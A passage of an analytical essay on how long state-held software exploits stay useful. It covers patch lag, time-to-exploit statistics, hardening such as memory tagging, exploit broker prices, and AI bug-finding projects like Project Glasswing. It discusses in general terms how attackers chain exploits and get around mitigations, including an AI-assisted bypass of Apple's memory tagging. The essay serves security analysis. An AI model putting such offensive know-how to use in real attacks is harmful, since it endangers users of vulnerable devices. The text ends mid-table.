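The largest current set of patching data appears in Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report. The report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Qualys, which sells tools for finding unpatched flaws, supplied the patching records. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* describes more than a billion records from 10,000 organisations over four years. The records cover only flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

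The median time from detecting one of these flaws to fixing it was 9 days. This makes patching look faster than it is, because an unfixed flaw has no repair time and presumably isn't counted in the median. Qualys therefore also calculated a survival curve, which includes unfixed flaws and is the method Ablon and Bogart used for exploits. Twenty-eight days after CISA listed a flaw, 35 percent of cases (each case being one flaw on one machine) were still open, up from 27 percent a year earlier. About 9 percent, or 47 million cases, had no prospect of being fixed soon.

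Abbasi, who works for Qualys, blames the growing workload. The number of cases rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million, which gave attackers about six times as many openings, even though the share still open fell from about 45 to 35 percent. Some of the growth may reflect a longer catalogue or more Qualys customers. Abbasi concludes that organisations need automated patching, which is also in Qualys's commercial interest. The data are weak evidence for a fixed limit on how fast organisations can patch, since they patched faster in 2024, when their workload was smaller.

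Patching across the whole internet is probably slower than in this sample. The organisations in it pay to have their machines scanned, and a government agency has publicly called these flaws urgent. The sample probably includes few home routers or small shops.

### What remains exposed after a year

Suppose a million machines have a flaw, and every 40 days, half of those still exposed receive the patch. After *t* days, the exposed share is

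2^(−t/40).

If a share *u* of the machines never receives the patch, the exposed share is instead

u + (1 − u) × 2^(−t/40).

The table compares the two cases, with *u* at 10 percent in the second.

| Days after the patch | Exposed if everyone eventually updates | Exposed if 10% never update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 50% | 55% |
| 80 | 25% | 32.5% |
| 120 | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| 200 | 3.1% | 12.8% |
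| 365 | 0.2% | 10.2% |

After 40 days the two cases are similar. After a year, about 1,800 machines are exposed in the first case and about 101,600 in the second. Faster patching would barely reduce the second figure. If the exposed share halved every 20 days instead of every 40, about three machines would remain exposed after a year in the first case and just over 100,000 in the second.

The organisations in Qualys's data patch faster than this at first, with a halving time of roughly 16 days and about 9 percent left over. After a year, though, their exposed share would be nearly as large as in the example. "Never" is an exaggeration for some of these machines, since owners eventually replace old equipment, but that can take many years.

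### How soon attackers start

Patch lag helps attackers only if they have an exploit ready. Time-to-exploit is the time from public disclosure of a vulnerability to its first known exploitation. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures it from the release of the patch instead. Mandiant's average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

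The figure for a flaw is negative if attackers exploited it before the patch came out, and one very early attack can make the average negative too. If attackers first exploit one flaw 100 days before its patch and four others 5, 10, 20 and 30 days after theirs, the mean is −7 days, even though attackers started after the patch in four of the five cases.

In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) takes the average of −7 to mean that exploitation routinely begins before a patch exists, but the average alone cannot establish this. The three flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations are better evidence, because all three began as zero-days. But the report draws on more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant's own investigations, and organisations that call in Mandiant have probably suffered more serious attacks than most.

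The Zero Day Clock, a website that compiles public records of exploitation, reports an even sharper fall. The table in its *Methodology* gives a median of 771 days for flaws from 2018, 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023 and zero for 2025. The 2025 figure is based on 483 flaws. Mayoral-Vilches points out that most of the fall came before AI systems were ready to find and exploit flaws.

The zero is partly an effect of rounding. Some of the site's sources give only the date of an attack, so the site records an attack on the day of publication as zero, whether it came nine hours before or nine hours after. An earlier version of the method, described on the Zero Day Clock site, also changed every negative value to zero before calculating the median. Since 54 percent of the 2025 flaws had a value of zero or less, the median under that rule had to be zero. Mayoral-Vilches, who uses the data to argue that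 European product rules are out of date, accepts the rounding problem and trusts only the direction and rough size of the fall.

Recent flaws have also had less time to be exploited long after publication. The website last audited its table in May 2026, about 16 months after the first flaws of 2025 were published, so no flaw from 2025 could yet have a time-to-exploit of 771 days, the median for 2018. Attackers will presumably first exploit some of them in 2027 or later, which will raise the average for 2025. The newest figures are especially unstable. The mean for 2026 was 2.4 days in May, when the table included only 44 flaws from that year, and about three hours in July. By August it was −23 hours, according to Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*.

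Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, raises a different problem. The website dates disclosure from a flaw's entry in the CVE list, the public register that numbers known flaws, and an entry can appear long after the flaw became public. Suppose a maker announces a flaw on 1 March, attackers first exploit it on 10 March, and the entry appears on 20 March. The attack came nine days after the announcement, but the website would date it ten days before disclosure. Jericho says the website shows 320 zero-days for 2024, compared with 89 in VulnDB, a commercial database that Jericho works on. Jericho therefore has an interest in the comparison, but 89 is much closer to the 78 that Charrier and colleagues counted.

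### Attackers also start on old flaws

The security firm VulnCheck found no steady rise in early exploitation (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*). Among flaws with new evidence of exploitation in 2024, attackers had exploited 23.6 percent on or before the day of the CVE entry. The share rose to 28.9 percent in 2025 and fell back to 23.4 percent in the first half of 2026. These figures also use the CVE date, which a VulnCheck researcher called a simplification in Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

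VulnCheck's median time from CVE entry to exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. The Zero Day Clock takes much of its data from VulnCheck, but its median is zero because it groups flaws by the year in their CVE number. Its group for 2025 therefore contains only new flaws. VulnCheck groups flaws by when evidence of exploitation first appeared, so a flaw from 2019 that attackers first exploited in 2026 counts towards 2026.

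The second method is more useful for judging whether old flaws still attract attackers. VulnCheck gives these ages at first known exploitation:

| Time since the CVE entry | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2 to 4 years | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
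| More than 4 years | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

In the first half of 2026, about 30 percent of the flaws were more than a year old when someone first noticed an attack on them, down from 36 percent in 2025. Part of the drop may be because attackers had more new flaws to choose from, as the number of CVE entries grew by 45 percent in six months. A third of the flaws in the 2026 column were in software for running websites, often WordPress plugins, so the table is a better guide to common crime than to espionage.

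CISA's catalogue is smaller, and its flaws seem to be younger. Mayoral-Vilches examined 1,632 flaws in a European database that copies almost all its entries from CISA. The median delay between publication and listing was 202 days for flaws from 2021, 24 days for 2022 and 5 days for 2023, and it has stayed below ten days since. The early figures are too high because CISA started the catalogue only in November 2021 and had to add older flaws late. The recent figures are too low for the same reason as the Zero Day Clock's. The catalogue also misses many exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against vulnerable machines that it runs as bait, and CISA had listed only 12 of those flaws.

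All of these measures are based on when the first known attack happened, so they show little about how long an exploit keeps working. A flaw with a time-to-exploit of −7 days may still let attackers into some networks seven years later.

### States that used patched flaws

In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries published a joint warning about Chinese state-sponsored hackers whose activity partly overlapped with that of the group known as Salt Typhoon (CISA, 2025). Since at least 2021, the hackers had attacked telecommunications, government, transport and military networks around the world, often altering routers to keep their access. According to the warning, as published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, they had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws, and investigators had not seen them use any zero-days.

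The oldest flaw on the warning's list was in a Cisco feature called Smart Install. Cisco released a fix in 2018, but unpatched devices were still exposed seven years later, according to Route Fifty's *Salt Typhoon hackers exploited stolen credentials and a 7-year-old software flaw* (2025). The exploit was therefore still useful in a major espionage campaign.

Besides exploiting old flaws, the hackers used stolen passwords, and the agencies admitted that they still knew too little about how the break-ins began. The hackers may have had zero-days that nobody detected, or may have saved them for better-defended targets. N-days also suited their methods, because they attacked large numbers of exposed devices at once, and if one router had the patch, another might not. They used these devices, including some that belonged to organisations of no interest to them, as routes into other networks.

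A patch can also attract new attackers. Several groups exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, before SAP patched it in April 2025. Help Net Security reported that several suspected Chinese espionage groups exploited it afterwards. Microsoft's SharePoint had a similar flaw, which at least two groups exploited before the July patch and three more after it. The flaw may have become useful to the later groups only once it was disclosed.

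An n-day is still worth less than the same exploit was as a zero-day. Defenders know what to look for, security products may recognise the attack, and a rival may already have broken into the same machine. The intruder also has to find unpatched targets, though it can often do this by scanning the internet for old versions of the software.

### Variants of patched flaws

A patch can fail even on a machine that has installed it if the maker fixed only part of the problem. Google found that 17 of the 41 zero-days it had counted for 2022 at the time were variants of flaws that were already public. Eight of those 17 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021.

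Google distinguishes between a correct patch, which fully closes the flaw it addresses, and a comprehensive one, which also closes the same flaw wherever else it occurs. Makers often block only the route a particular exploit took. In the invented gateway from earlier, the company might add the missing check to the login message but forget that the password-reset message lacks it too. The agency's exploit would stop working, but the agency's developers would know where to look for another.

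Software makers also sometimes undo their own fixes. Programmers working on WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser, fixed one flaw in 2013 and accidentally brought it back in 2016, and attackers were exploiting it in 2022. Stone (2022), then on Google's Project Zero team, estimated that more thorough patching and testing could have prevented at least half of the zero-days found in the first six months of that year.

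A holder who already knows the code may therefore replace a lost exploit sooner than someone starting from scratch. But the maker and other researchers can study the same patch, so the holder has to find the variant before they do.

The 2022 share may not be typical. Google had found 25 percent in 2020, and said the rise could mean that attackers were using more variants, that software makers were patching less thoroughly, or that defenders had become better at recognising variants. Google has since raised its count of 2022 zero-days to 63, and the added ones may include a different share of variants.

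### Expired against which target

The value of an old exploit depends heavily on how much choice of targets the attacker has. Suppose that 10 percent of organisations have not installed a patch after a year. If a state needs to enter one particular ministry and knows nothing about its patching, the exploit has a 10 percent chance of working. If any of 20 telephone companies would do, and their patching habits are independent, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 88 percent. In the example where everyone eventually updates, the chance for the same 20 companies would be less than 4 percent.

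The same exploit can therefore be nearly useless for one operation and reliable for another on the same day. A military planner with only one possible target may have to abandon it as soon as the patch comes out, but an intelligence service that wants telephone records from somewhere in a region can keep using it for years.

This makes it difficult to decide when to remove an exploit from a count of an arsenal. Removing it on the day of the patch leaves out access that the state still has, while waiting until the last exposed machine is gone fills the count with exploits that work only against forgotten routers. RAND avoided the problem in its average life of 6.9 years only by ending each exploit's life at public disclosure. Whether an exploit has expired also depends on the target. The Smart Install exploit stopped working in 2018 against companies that installed Cisco's fix that year, but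 in 2025 it still worked against those that never had.

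## How hardened platforms shorten the life of exploits

A mitigation blocks a whole technique, so it can stop exploits even for flaws the defender has never seen, whereas a patch removes one flaw and an attacker who knows of another can carry on.

Google's engineers found a flaw in CrabbyAVIF, a code library that handles image files on Android, before the library's public release. The flaw let data run past the end of the memory set aside for it, which often lets an attacker take over a program. But Android's standard memory allocator, the code that hands out memory to programs, already placed forbidden zones around some blocks, and the overflow hit one of these zones and crashed the program. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that nobody could have exploited the flaw on phones with that allocator, though not every Android phone has it.

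Programmers can also remove a whole class of flaws by changing how they write code. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor recalls an old web application in which every database query was open to injection, meaning a visitor could run database commands by typing them into a form. The team wrote a single safe function, moved every query to it and banned all other methods. This fixed thousands of flaws in a week or two, and an automatic check stopped programmers from reintroducing them.

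### The main kinds of hardening

Many mitigations deal with memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch. In a buffer overflow, the program writes past the end of a block of memory. In a use-after-free, it keeps using a block it has already released, which may now hold other data. Google estimated that memory-safety flaws made up 75 percent of the flaws used in zero-day exploits, according to ITPro's *Inside Google's "promising and pragmatic" approach*.

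Randomising the memory layout makes these flaws harder to exploit. Each time a program starts, the operating system puts its code and data at different addresses, so an exploit can't rely on a fixed location. A wrong guess usually crashes the program. Attackers therefore often look for a second flaw that reveals an address, which adds a link to the exploit chain.

Browsers run web pages in a confined compartment called a sandbox. Apple has cut Safari's sandbox off from thousands of channels to other parts of the system. An attacker who had planned to escape through one of those channels needs a new route, even if Apple never knew about the flaw at the other end.

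Control-flow checks protect the order in which a program runs its code. Many exploits overwrite the address of the next instruction so that the program jumps to a place the attacker chose. Since 2018, iPhone chips have added a cryptographic signature to such addresses and checked it before the jump. Attackers can sometimes avoid the check by changing only data, such as a user's permissions.

Memory tagging catches the invalid memory access that an exploit relies on. Apple built it into the iPhone 17 in 2025 and describes the design in *Memory Integrity Enforcement*. The system gives each small block of memory a secret tag, and any request to use the block must carry the same tag. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, which stops overflows from one into the next. The system also changes a block's tag before reusing it, which stops use-after-free attacks. If the tags don't match, the phone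 immediately shuts the program down and logs the event. A failed attack can therefore leave evidence, so tagging may reduce an exploit's stealth as well as its persistence.

Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Apple's Swift, prevent most of these mistakes. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines and its Rust code has 0.2. The Rust figure comes from a single flaw in about 5 million lines, and people have had less time to search the newer code. But even if the Rust code contained another 49 flaws, its rate would be 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the C and C++ rate.

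Automatic updates shorten patch lag, and automatic restarts limit how long an attacker keeps access to a device. An iPhone that nobody has used for 72 hours restarts into a more secure state. Restarting also removes some spyware, as it did in Operation Triangulation. Schneier (2026) cites a 404 Media report that Magnet Forensics, which sells phone-unlocking tools to police, has found a way around the 72-hour restart.

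### Why longer chains expire sooner

Each added barrier may mean another link in the chain. If the links fail independently, each with the 87 percent chance of lasting a year that RAND's records imply, longer chains do much worse:

| Links in the chain | Chance that the whole chain lasts a year | Mean life of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 76% | 3.5 years |
| 3 | 66% | 2.3 years |
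| 4 | 57% | 1.7 years |
| 5 | 50% | 1.4 years |

The figure for four links is 0.87⁴, or about 0.57. A state could hold durable exploits and still lose its four-link chains about every 20 months.

Spares help a great deal if exploits fail independently. With two interchangeable exploits for each of the four links, the chance of still having a working chain after a year rises to about 93 percent, but the state has to find and maintain eight exploits to attack one kind of phone.

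But links often fail together. When Kaspersky recovered the Triangulation chain, the attackers lost four zero-days at about the same time. A new mitigation can also block several links at once. If all four links always failed together, the chain would last the year 87 percent of the time, the same as a single exploit. If no two ever failed in the same year, it would last 48 percent of the time. Because failures often share a cause, the 57 percent estimate is too low for a chain without spares, and the 93 percent estimate is too high for a chain with spares, since whatever destroys an exploit may destroy its substitute too.

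Apple's tests suggest that spare flaws are little use against a strong mitigation. Its offensive research team tried to rebuild real exploit chains for devices with memory tagging. An attacker who loses one memory-safety flaw can usually swap in another, but the team could not restore any of the chains that way because the protection had blocked later steps. Apple adds that when one step breaks, attackers usually can't reuse most of the other parts either. In the table, such a loss counts as one broken link, but the holder may have to start again with entirely new flaws.

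### Fewer memory flaws in Android

Apple was judging its own product. Google also reports on its own work, but its figures cover six years of flaws in Android, where outsiders look for flaws too. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, according to Google (2024), and to below 20 percent in 2025, according to Vander Stoep. Their number also fell, so the smaller share wasn't simply the result of other kinds of flaw becoming more common. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory-safety flaws for 2019, and Google projected 36 for 2024.

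Google did this without rewriting most of the old code. Its programmers moved new work to memory-safe languages and largely left the rest alone, apart from fixing bugs. That was enough because flaws are concentrated in recent code and become rarer as the code ages. If *m* is the average time a flaw survives in the code, the density of flaws in code that is *t* years old is roughly

D(t) = D(0) × e^(−t/m).

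Google says five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The lower figure implies an *m* of about 4.1 years, and the higher one about 2.5 years.

Both values are well below the 6.9 years in RAND's records. RAND started counting only when the group found the flaw, but this does not explain the gap, because with a constant rate of loss a flaw's expected remaining life is the same whenever someone finds it. It is more likely that RAND's flaws were harder to find and were in products that fewer people searched, which may also explain RAND's low rediscovery rate.

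The steady stock of exploits in an arsenal is S = a × L, where *a* is the number of exploits a state can acquire each year and *L* is their mean life. Safer languages lower *a*, and mitigations lower *L*. If both fell by half, the stock would eventually fall by three quarters. But Android's numbers are weaker evidence about arsenals than about code quality, because a spyware maker needs only a few good flaws, and 36 a year could still be enough.

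### What prices show

If hardening makes working exploits scarce, their price should rise, and offers for phone exploits have risen:

| Buyer and attack | Earlier maximum | Later maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Zerodium, iPhone attack needing no action by the victim | $1.5 million | $2 million (2019) |
| Crowdfense, top phone exploit | $3 million | $7 million (2024) |
| Apple, attack needing no action by the victim | $1 million | $2 million (2025) |
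| Google, lasting attack on the Pixel's security chip | $1 million | $1.5 million (2026) |

Zerodium and Crowdfense are brokers that resell exploits, mostly to governments, while Apple and Google pay for reports so that they can fix the flaws. The broker figures come from Schneier's *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*, SecurityWeek and 9to5Mac. Apple quadrupled its reward for a one-click attack to $1 million and said its defences had made working exploits harder and slower to develop. The November 2026 show notes for Security Conversations' *Bruce Dang on Calif, iOS Exploit Chains, AI Hacker Takeover* mentioned a $50 million iPhone exploit chain that its makers refused to sell.

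Scarcity is only one reason exploits are expensive. In Dark Reading's *Bug Bounty Awards Climb as Software Security Improves*, one expert attributed high prices to governments with plenty of money, and another to the small number of usable iPhone exploits. When a Russian broker, Operation Zero, offered $20 million for phone exploit chains in 2023, 9to5Mac's *iOS and Android security is driving up the price* cited the war in Ukraine as well as better security. Brokers also pay for secrecy. ForkLog explains that they don't tell the product's maker about the flaw, so the buyer can keep using it.

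Published prices are also offers, and few outsiders know what buyers actually paid. Operation Zero's chief executive said that its rivals' public lists were probably out of date. Software makers' rewards also depend on policy. SecurityWeek reported that in 2026 Google raised its top Android rewards but cut standard payments for Chrome flaws, to attract more useful reports in response to AI bug finding. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google as saying that changes to its products were making full exploit chains increasingly difficult, so the lower payments are not evidence that Chrome had become easier to attack.

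Exploit prices would be hard to interpret even with a perfect record of sales. If a phone chain needs five exploits where it once needed three, its price can rise although each exploit is as easy to find as before. A shorter expected life pushes the price down, because a buyer should pay less for something that will soon stop working.

Prices on a single broker's list avoid some of these problems. *Edge Under Siege*, a 2026 report by the security company TrendAI, reproduces Crowdfense's prices of $5 million to $7 million for a full iPhone chain and $100,000 for an exploit that runs code on a Cisco or Fortinet device. The phone price is higher partly because it buys a whole chain. If the chain has four links, each costs at least $1.25 million on average, still more than 12 times as much as the Cisco exploit. Greater demand for phone exploits may explain some of the remaining gap, but spies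 clearly want access to network equipment too.

### Where attackers have gone instead

Exploits are cheaper for devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls and gateways. Google's 2025 count of zero-days, which includes a record low for browsers, fits a shift towards these devices. TrendAI describes four major campaigns within 18 months against Ivanti Connect Secure, a gateway with about 33,000 installations. These gateways connect directly to an organisation's directory of user accounts, so one break-in gives an attacker immediate access to the internal network. One of the exploited flaws was a simple buffer overflow, a type of bug that mitigations have targeted for decades.

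Hardened phones are probably only part of the reason for this shift. Edge devices face the internet and often go unmonitored, which would attract spies even if phones were easy to attack. For some purposes, though, they are a poor substitute for phones, since a firewall exploit won't expose a dissident's private messages.

When an exploit is cheap to replace, it is also worth using on less important operations. TrendAI found signs of this in files from the computer of a hacker, probably working for China, who seemed to treat exploits for edge devices as expendable. A rise in the number of zero-days detected in these devices may therefore be partly due to attackers taking more risks with them.

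Other attackers still target phones but look for old ones. Apple, which has 2.35 billion devices in use, offers its memory tagging only on recent chips, starting with the A19 and M5. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Sekoia found attack code that hackers had planted on websites in the United States, Ukraine, the Czech Republic and Bulgaria. The code identified each visitor's phone and delivered a matching exploit chain for older versions of iOS or of Chrome on Android. Phones with the latest software were safe. Sekoia attributed the campaign, with moderate to high confidence, to a group that many analysts link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

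Updates can't fix a flaw in the hardware. In June 2026 researchers published an exploit for the start-up code permanently built into Apple's A12 and A13 chips at the factory. Gizchina's *Apple's Newest Unpatchable Exploit Hits iPhone XR to iPhone 11* (2026) notes that no software update can remove the flaw. The iPhone 11 still receives the newest version of iOS, so even a fully updated phone can have the flaw. However, *Apple users told to watch out for 'unpatchable' iPhone security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the attack is difficult and requires physical access to the phone.

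An attacker can also avoid some barriers by accepting less data or shorter access. On some iPhones, the code that Sekoia found stole only browser cookies, which can let an intruder into someone's webmail without a password. The code did not stay on the phone afterwards, so the attackers didn't need an exploit to keep it there after a restart. Hardening may therefore reduce what an attacker gets without stopping the break-in. Mark Dowd, who runs a firm that develops exploits, discussed this possibility in Security Conversations' *Mark Dowd on AI hacking, exploit chains, zero-day sales* (2026).

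### Attacks on the newest defences

Memory tagging has not stopped every attack on the latest devices. With help from the AI model Claude Mythos, the small research firm Calif found two flaws in late April 2026 and by 1 May had an exploit that worked on an M5 Mac despite Apple's tagging. The exploit changes only data and gives full control to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. An outside attacker would need to combine it with other exploits. Apple had patched a related flaw by 23 May, according to ironPeak's *Pardon MIE?* (2026), so a patch can still disable an exploit that gets past a mitigation.

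In October, Calif's *iPhone* (2026) showed attacks on iPhones through Signal and iMessage. iTnews reported that Apple responded to the bypass of its memory protection with an iOS update. On 3 November, Calif posted a video of an exploit on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts many features to protect people at high risk. Calif had released no technical details by 8 November. In March, Apple had said it knew of no successful spyware attack on a device in that mode, which does not rule out undetected attacks.

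Spyware makers still get into phones. *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a flaw in Apple's graphics software that Meta's security team reported in September. NSO reportedly kept several zero-days in reserve, according to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a 'zero-day.' The spyware industry is watching*. Hardening makes such reserves more expensive, which favours vendors with rich customers.

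A protection can also be weaker than its users think, so they may underestimate how long exploits can last. Microsoft's Secure Boot is supposed to stop malicious code from loading before Windows does. Schneier reports that attackers could easily have bypassed it for 13 of its 14 years, because Microsoft never revoked its approval of some old, defective start-up programs.

### Which exploits hardening leaves alone

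Full chains against new phones lose the most, because they have many links and most of those links depend on memory-safety flaws. Older phones remain exposed until their owners replace them. Suppose an exploit has a mean life of 6.9 years, and a target switches after four years on average to a phone that blocks it. If both losses happen at constant rates, the exploit works against that target for an average of

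1 / (1/6.9 + 1/4) ≈ 2.5 years.

The same exploit would keep its full 6.9 years against a factory controller that nobody replaces.

Hardening does little to the parts of an arsenal that don't depend on memory errors, such as stolen passwords and most payloads. Many flaws are also simple logic errors. Gaynor counts only six of the ten most common causes of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 as suitable for a fix that covers the whole class. The missing login check in the invented gateway is a logic error, so the agency could still get in without a password even if the company rewrote the gateway in Rust and ran it on a chip with memory tagging.

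## Whether AI empties cyber arsenals or refills them faster

Hardening makes flaws harder to exploit, while AI models that search code for flaws change how many are left to find. A state can use such a model to refill its arsenal, and a software maker can use the same model to fix the flaws the arsenal depends on. Since Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, security experts have disagreed about whether states or software makers will gain more.

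Matthew Green, a cryptography professor, expects the makers to win. *Everything is about to "go dark"* (Green, 2026), published in August, takes its title from the FBI's phrase for losing access to suspects' communications as encryption spread. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple unlock a gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the dispute ended when an outside company offered to hack the phone. Green argues that American agencies have since pressed less urgently for backdoors, openings that a maker deliberately builds in for the government, because they could buy tools that used accidental openings.

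Green thinks accidental openings will soon run out. Software makers are fixing decades' worth of bugs and rebuilding their development tools so that an AI model scans new code before release. He doubts that they will find every flaw, but predicts that major software will probably have no remotely exploitable bugs left within two years. Governments would then demand backdoors, which foreign spies could exploit too. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the same problem as a race between agencies that buy hacking tools and the AI systems that makers use to remove the flaws.

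Experts had mixed views on Green's argument when TechCrunch reported on it on 31 August, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Threatens Government Hacking Capabilities Amid Vulnerability Decline* (2026). Luna Tong called the present glut of flaws temporary. Hamid Kashfi, a security researcher, thought most bugs people find with AI go unreported. Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, expected agencies to feel no pressure for years.

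Tong's view is compatible with Green's, since a glut can come before a shortage. Kashfi's objection is more direct, because a maker cannot patch a flaw it doesn't know about, and finders may keep flaws secret. But the maker can also find flaws by scanning its own code, without waiting for outsiders to report them. Moussouris and Green could both be right if Green's two years apply to new phones and browsers while agencies keep breaking into older equipment.

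### Four effects on a stock of exploits

Much of the disagreement comes from treating AI bug finding as one change. It has at least four effects on a state that holds exploits:

| What AI speeds up | Result for the holder |
|---|---|
| The holder's own search for flaws | More acquisitions each year |
| Other people's discovery of the same flaws | Shorter lives, if the finders report them |
| Writing and installing patches | Shorter lives |
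| Turning a patch, or a rumour of a flaw, into an exploit | Known flaws become useful sooner, and to more attackers |

A stock settles at a size equal to yearly acquisitions multiplied by mean life, so the first effect can cancel the next two. The table below starts with 20 acquisitions a year and the 6.9-year mean life in RAND's records. It then shows the result of multiplying acquisitions by ten, dividing mean life by ten, or doing both.

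| Acquired each year | Mean life | Steady stock | Lost each year | List expired after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.9 years | 138 | 20 | 13% |
| 200 | 6.9 years | 1,380 | 200 | 13% |
| 20 | 0.69 years | 14 | 20 | 77% |
| 200 | 0.69 years | 138 | 200 | 77% |

If the state finds exploits ten times as fast and each lasts a tenth as long, it still holds 138, but most of the exploits on a list of its arsenal would be useless a year later.

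The third row shows the danger for a state that does not use AI while everyone else does. It finds exploits as fast as before, but it eventually loses nine-tenths of its stock because of other people's searches.

The size of the stock also depends on which change comes first. If discoveries rise tenfold before exploit lifespans shorten, the stock grows from 138 to about 306 in the first year, but if lifespans shorten first, it falls to about 43. Tong's temporary glut is to be expected if attackers can use a new flaw at once but software makers need months to fix it.

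Green's forecast goes further than any row of the table because he expects the flaws themselves to become scarce. If few are left, a state cannot keep acquiring exploits at the same rate by searching harder. A state that found five exploits a year, each lasting 0.69 years on average, would hold three or four at a time.

When vulnerabilities have shorter lives, developing an exploit also takes up a larger share of that time. RAND's developers typically needed 22 days to build an exploit, which is less than 1 percent of 6.9 years but about 9 percent of 0.69 years. A state would therefore need AI to speed up exploit development too, or it would lose a noticeable share of the vulnerabilities it found before it could use them.

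### How many flaws AI has found

In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the Mythos model so they could fix their software before attackers had similar models. After a month, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

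The totals have since grown much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws found through Glasswing between April and July, and another 5,500 from scans of open-source software by October. About a quarter of them were high or critical severity. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

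While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, Herr and colleagues counted 472 serious Firefox flaws reported from 2012 through 2016, although Mozilla's 271 may include less serious ones.

This result supports both sides of the dispute. Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws, so any state that held an exploit for one of them has lost it. But two releases of a browser share most of their code, so many of those flaws were presumably already in the code that Opus 4.6 searched. When a software maker stops finding flaws with one model, there may still be others that a better model could find.

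The flaws Anthropic has found are also a small part of the year's total. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 entries in the public CVE register to Anthropic by 9 November, or about 0.5 percent of those published this year, which implies a total between 80,000 and 98,000. Many of Anthropic's finds do not have an entry yet, and some never will, because makers often fix flaws in their own products without announcing them.

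Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) concluded from disclosure and exploitation statistics that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. AI is also changing the types of flaw that people discover. This matters for arsenals because an exploit is safer from AI searches if it uses a type of flaw that the models tend to miss.

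### What happened when maintainers checked

Someone has to confirm that a flaw reported by an AI model is real. By 22 May, Mythos had reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of those. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real and 1,094 (62.4 percent) to be high or critical.

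Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices, reported sceptically on a test in which Mythos produced five findings in curl. According to Garrity, three were false alarms, one was a bug that didn't affect security, and one was a real vulnerability. By November, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck.

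Stenberg's test is good evidence against taking raw counts at face value, but weaker evidence against Green. Programmers have searched curl intensively for years, so a strong model may have found only one flaw there partly because few are left. Green expects the same to happen to other well-maintained software. The later reports complicate this reading, since the maintainers had not rejected 15 of the 34.

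Bruce Schneier raised a different doubt in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures whose details it would not release. However, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. The ranking matters little for arsenals, because if other models are just as good, even more people can find the flaws that a state is holding.

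VulnCheck has so far found evidence that attackers exploited only two of the 442 flaws. The Hacker News interprets a similar figure as a sign that many AI-found flaws are not exploitable or would do little damage. Vendors may also have fixed some flaws before attackers could use them, and the count would probably miss a spy agency's quiet use of a flaw. Still, a total in the tens of thousands is weak evidence of how many flaws would get a state into a well-defended target.

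### How many flaws makers have fixed

Finding a flaw does not close it, and for open-source software the patches have come slowly. The counts of fixed flaws use very different denominators:

| Date in 2026 | What the total includes | Total | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | High or critical flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 530 | 75 (14%) |
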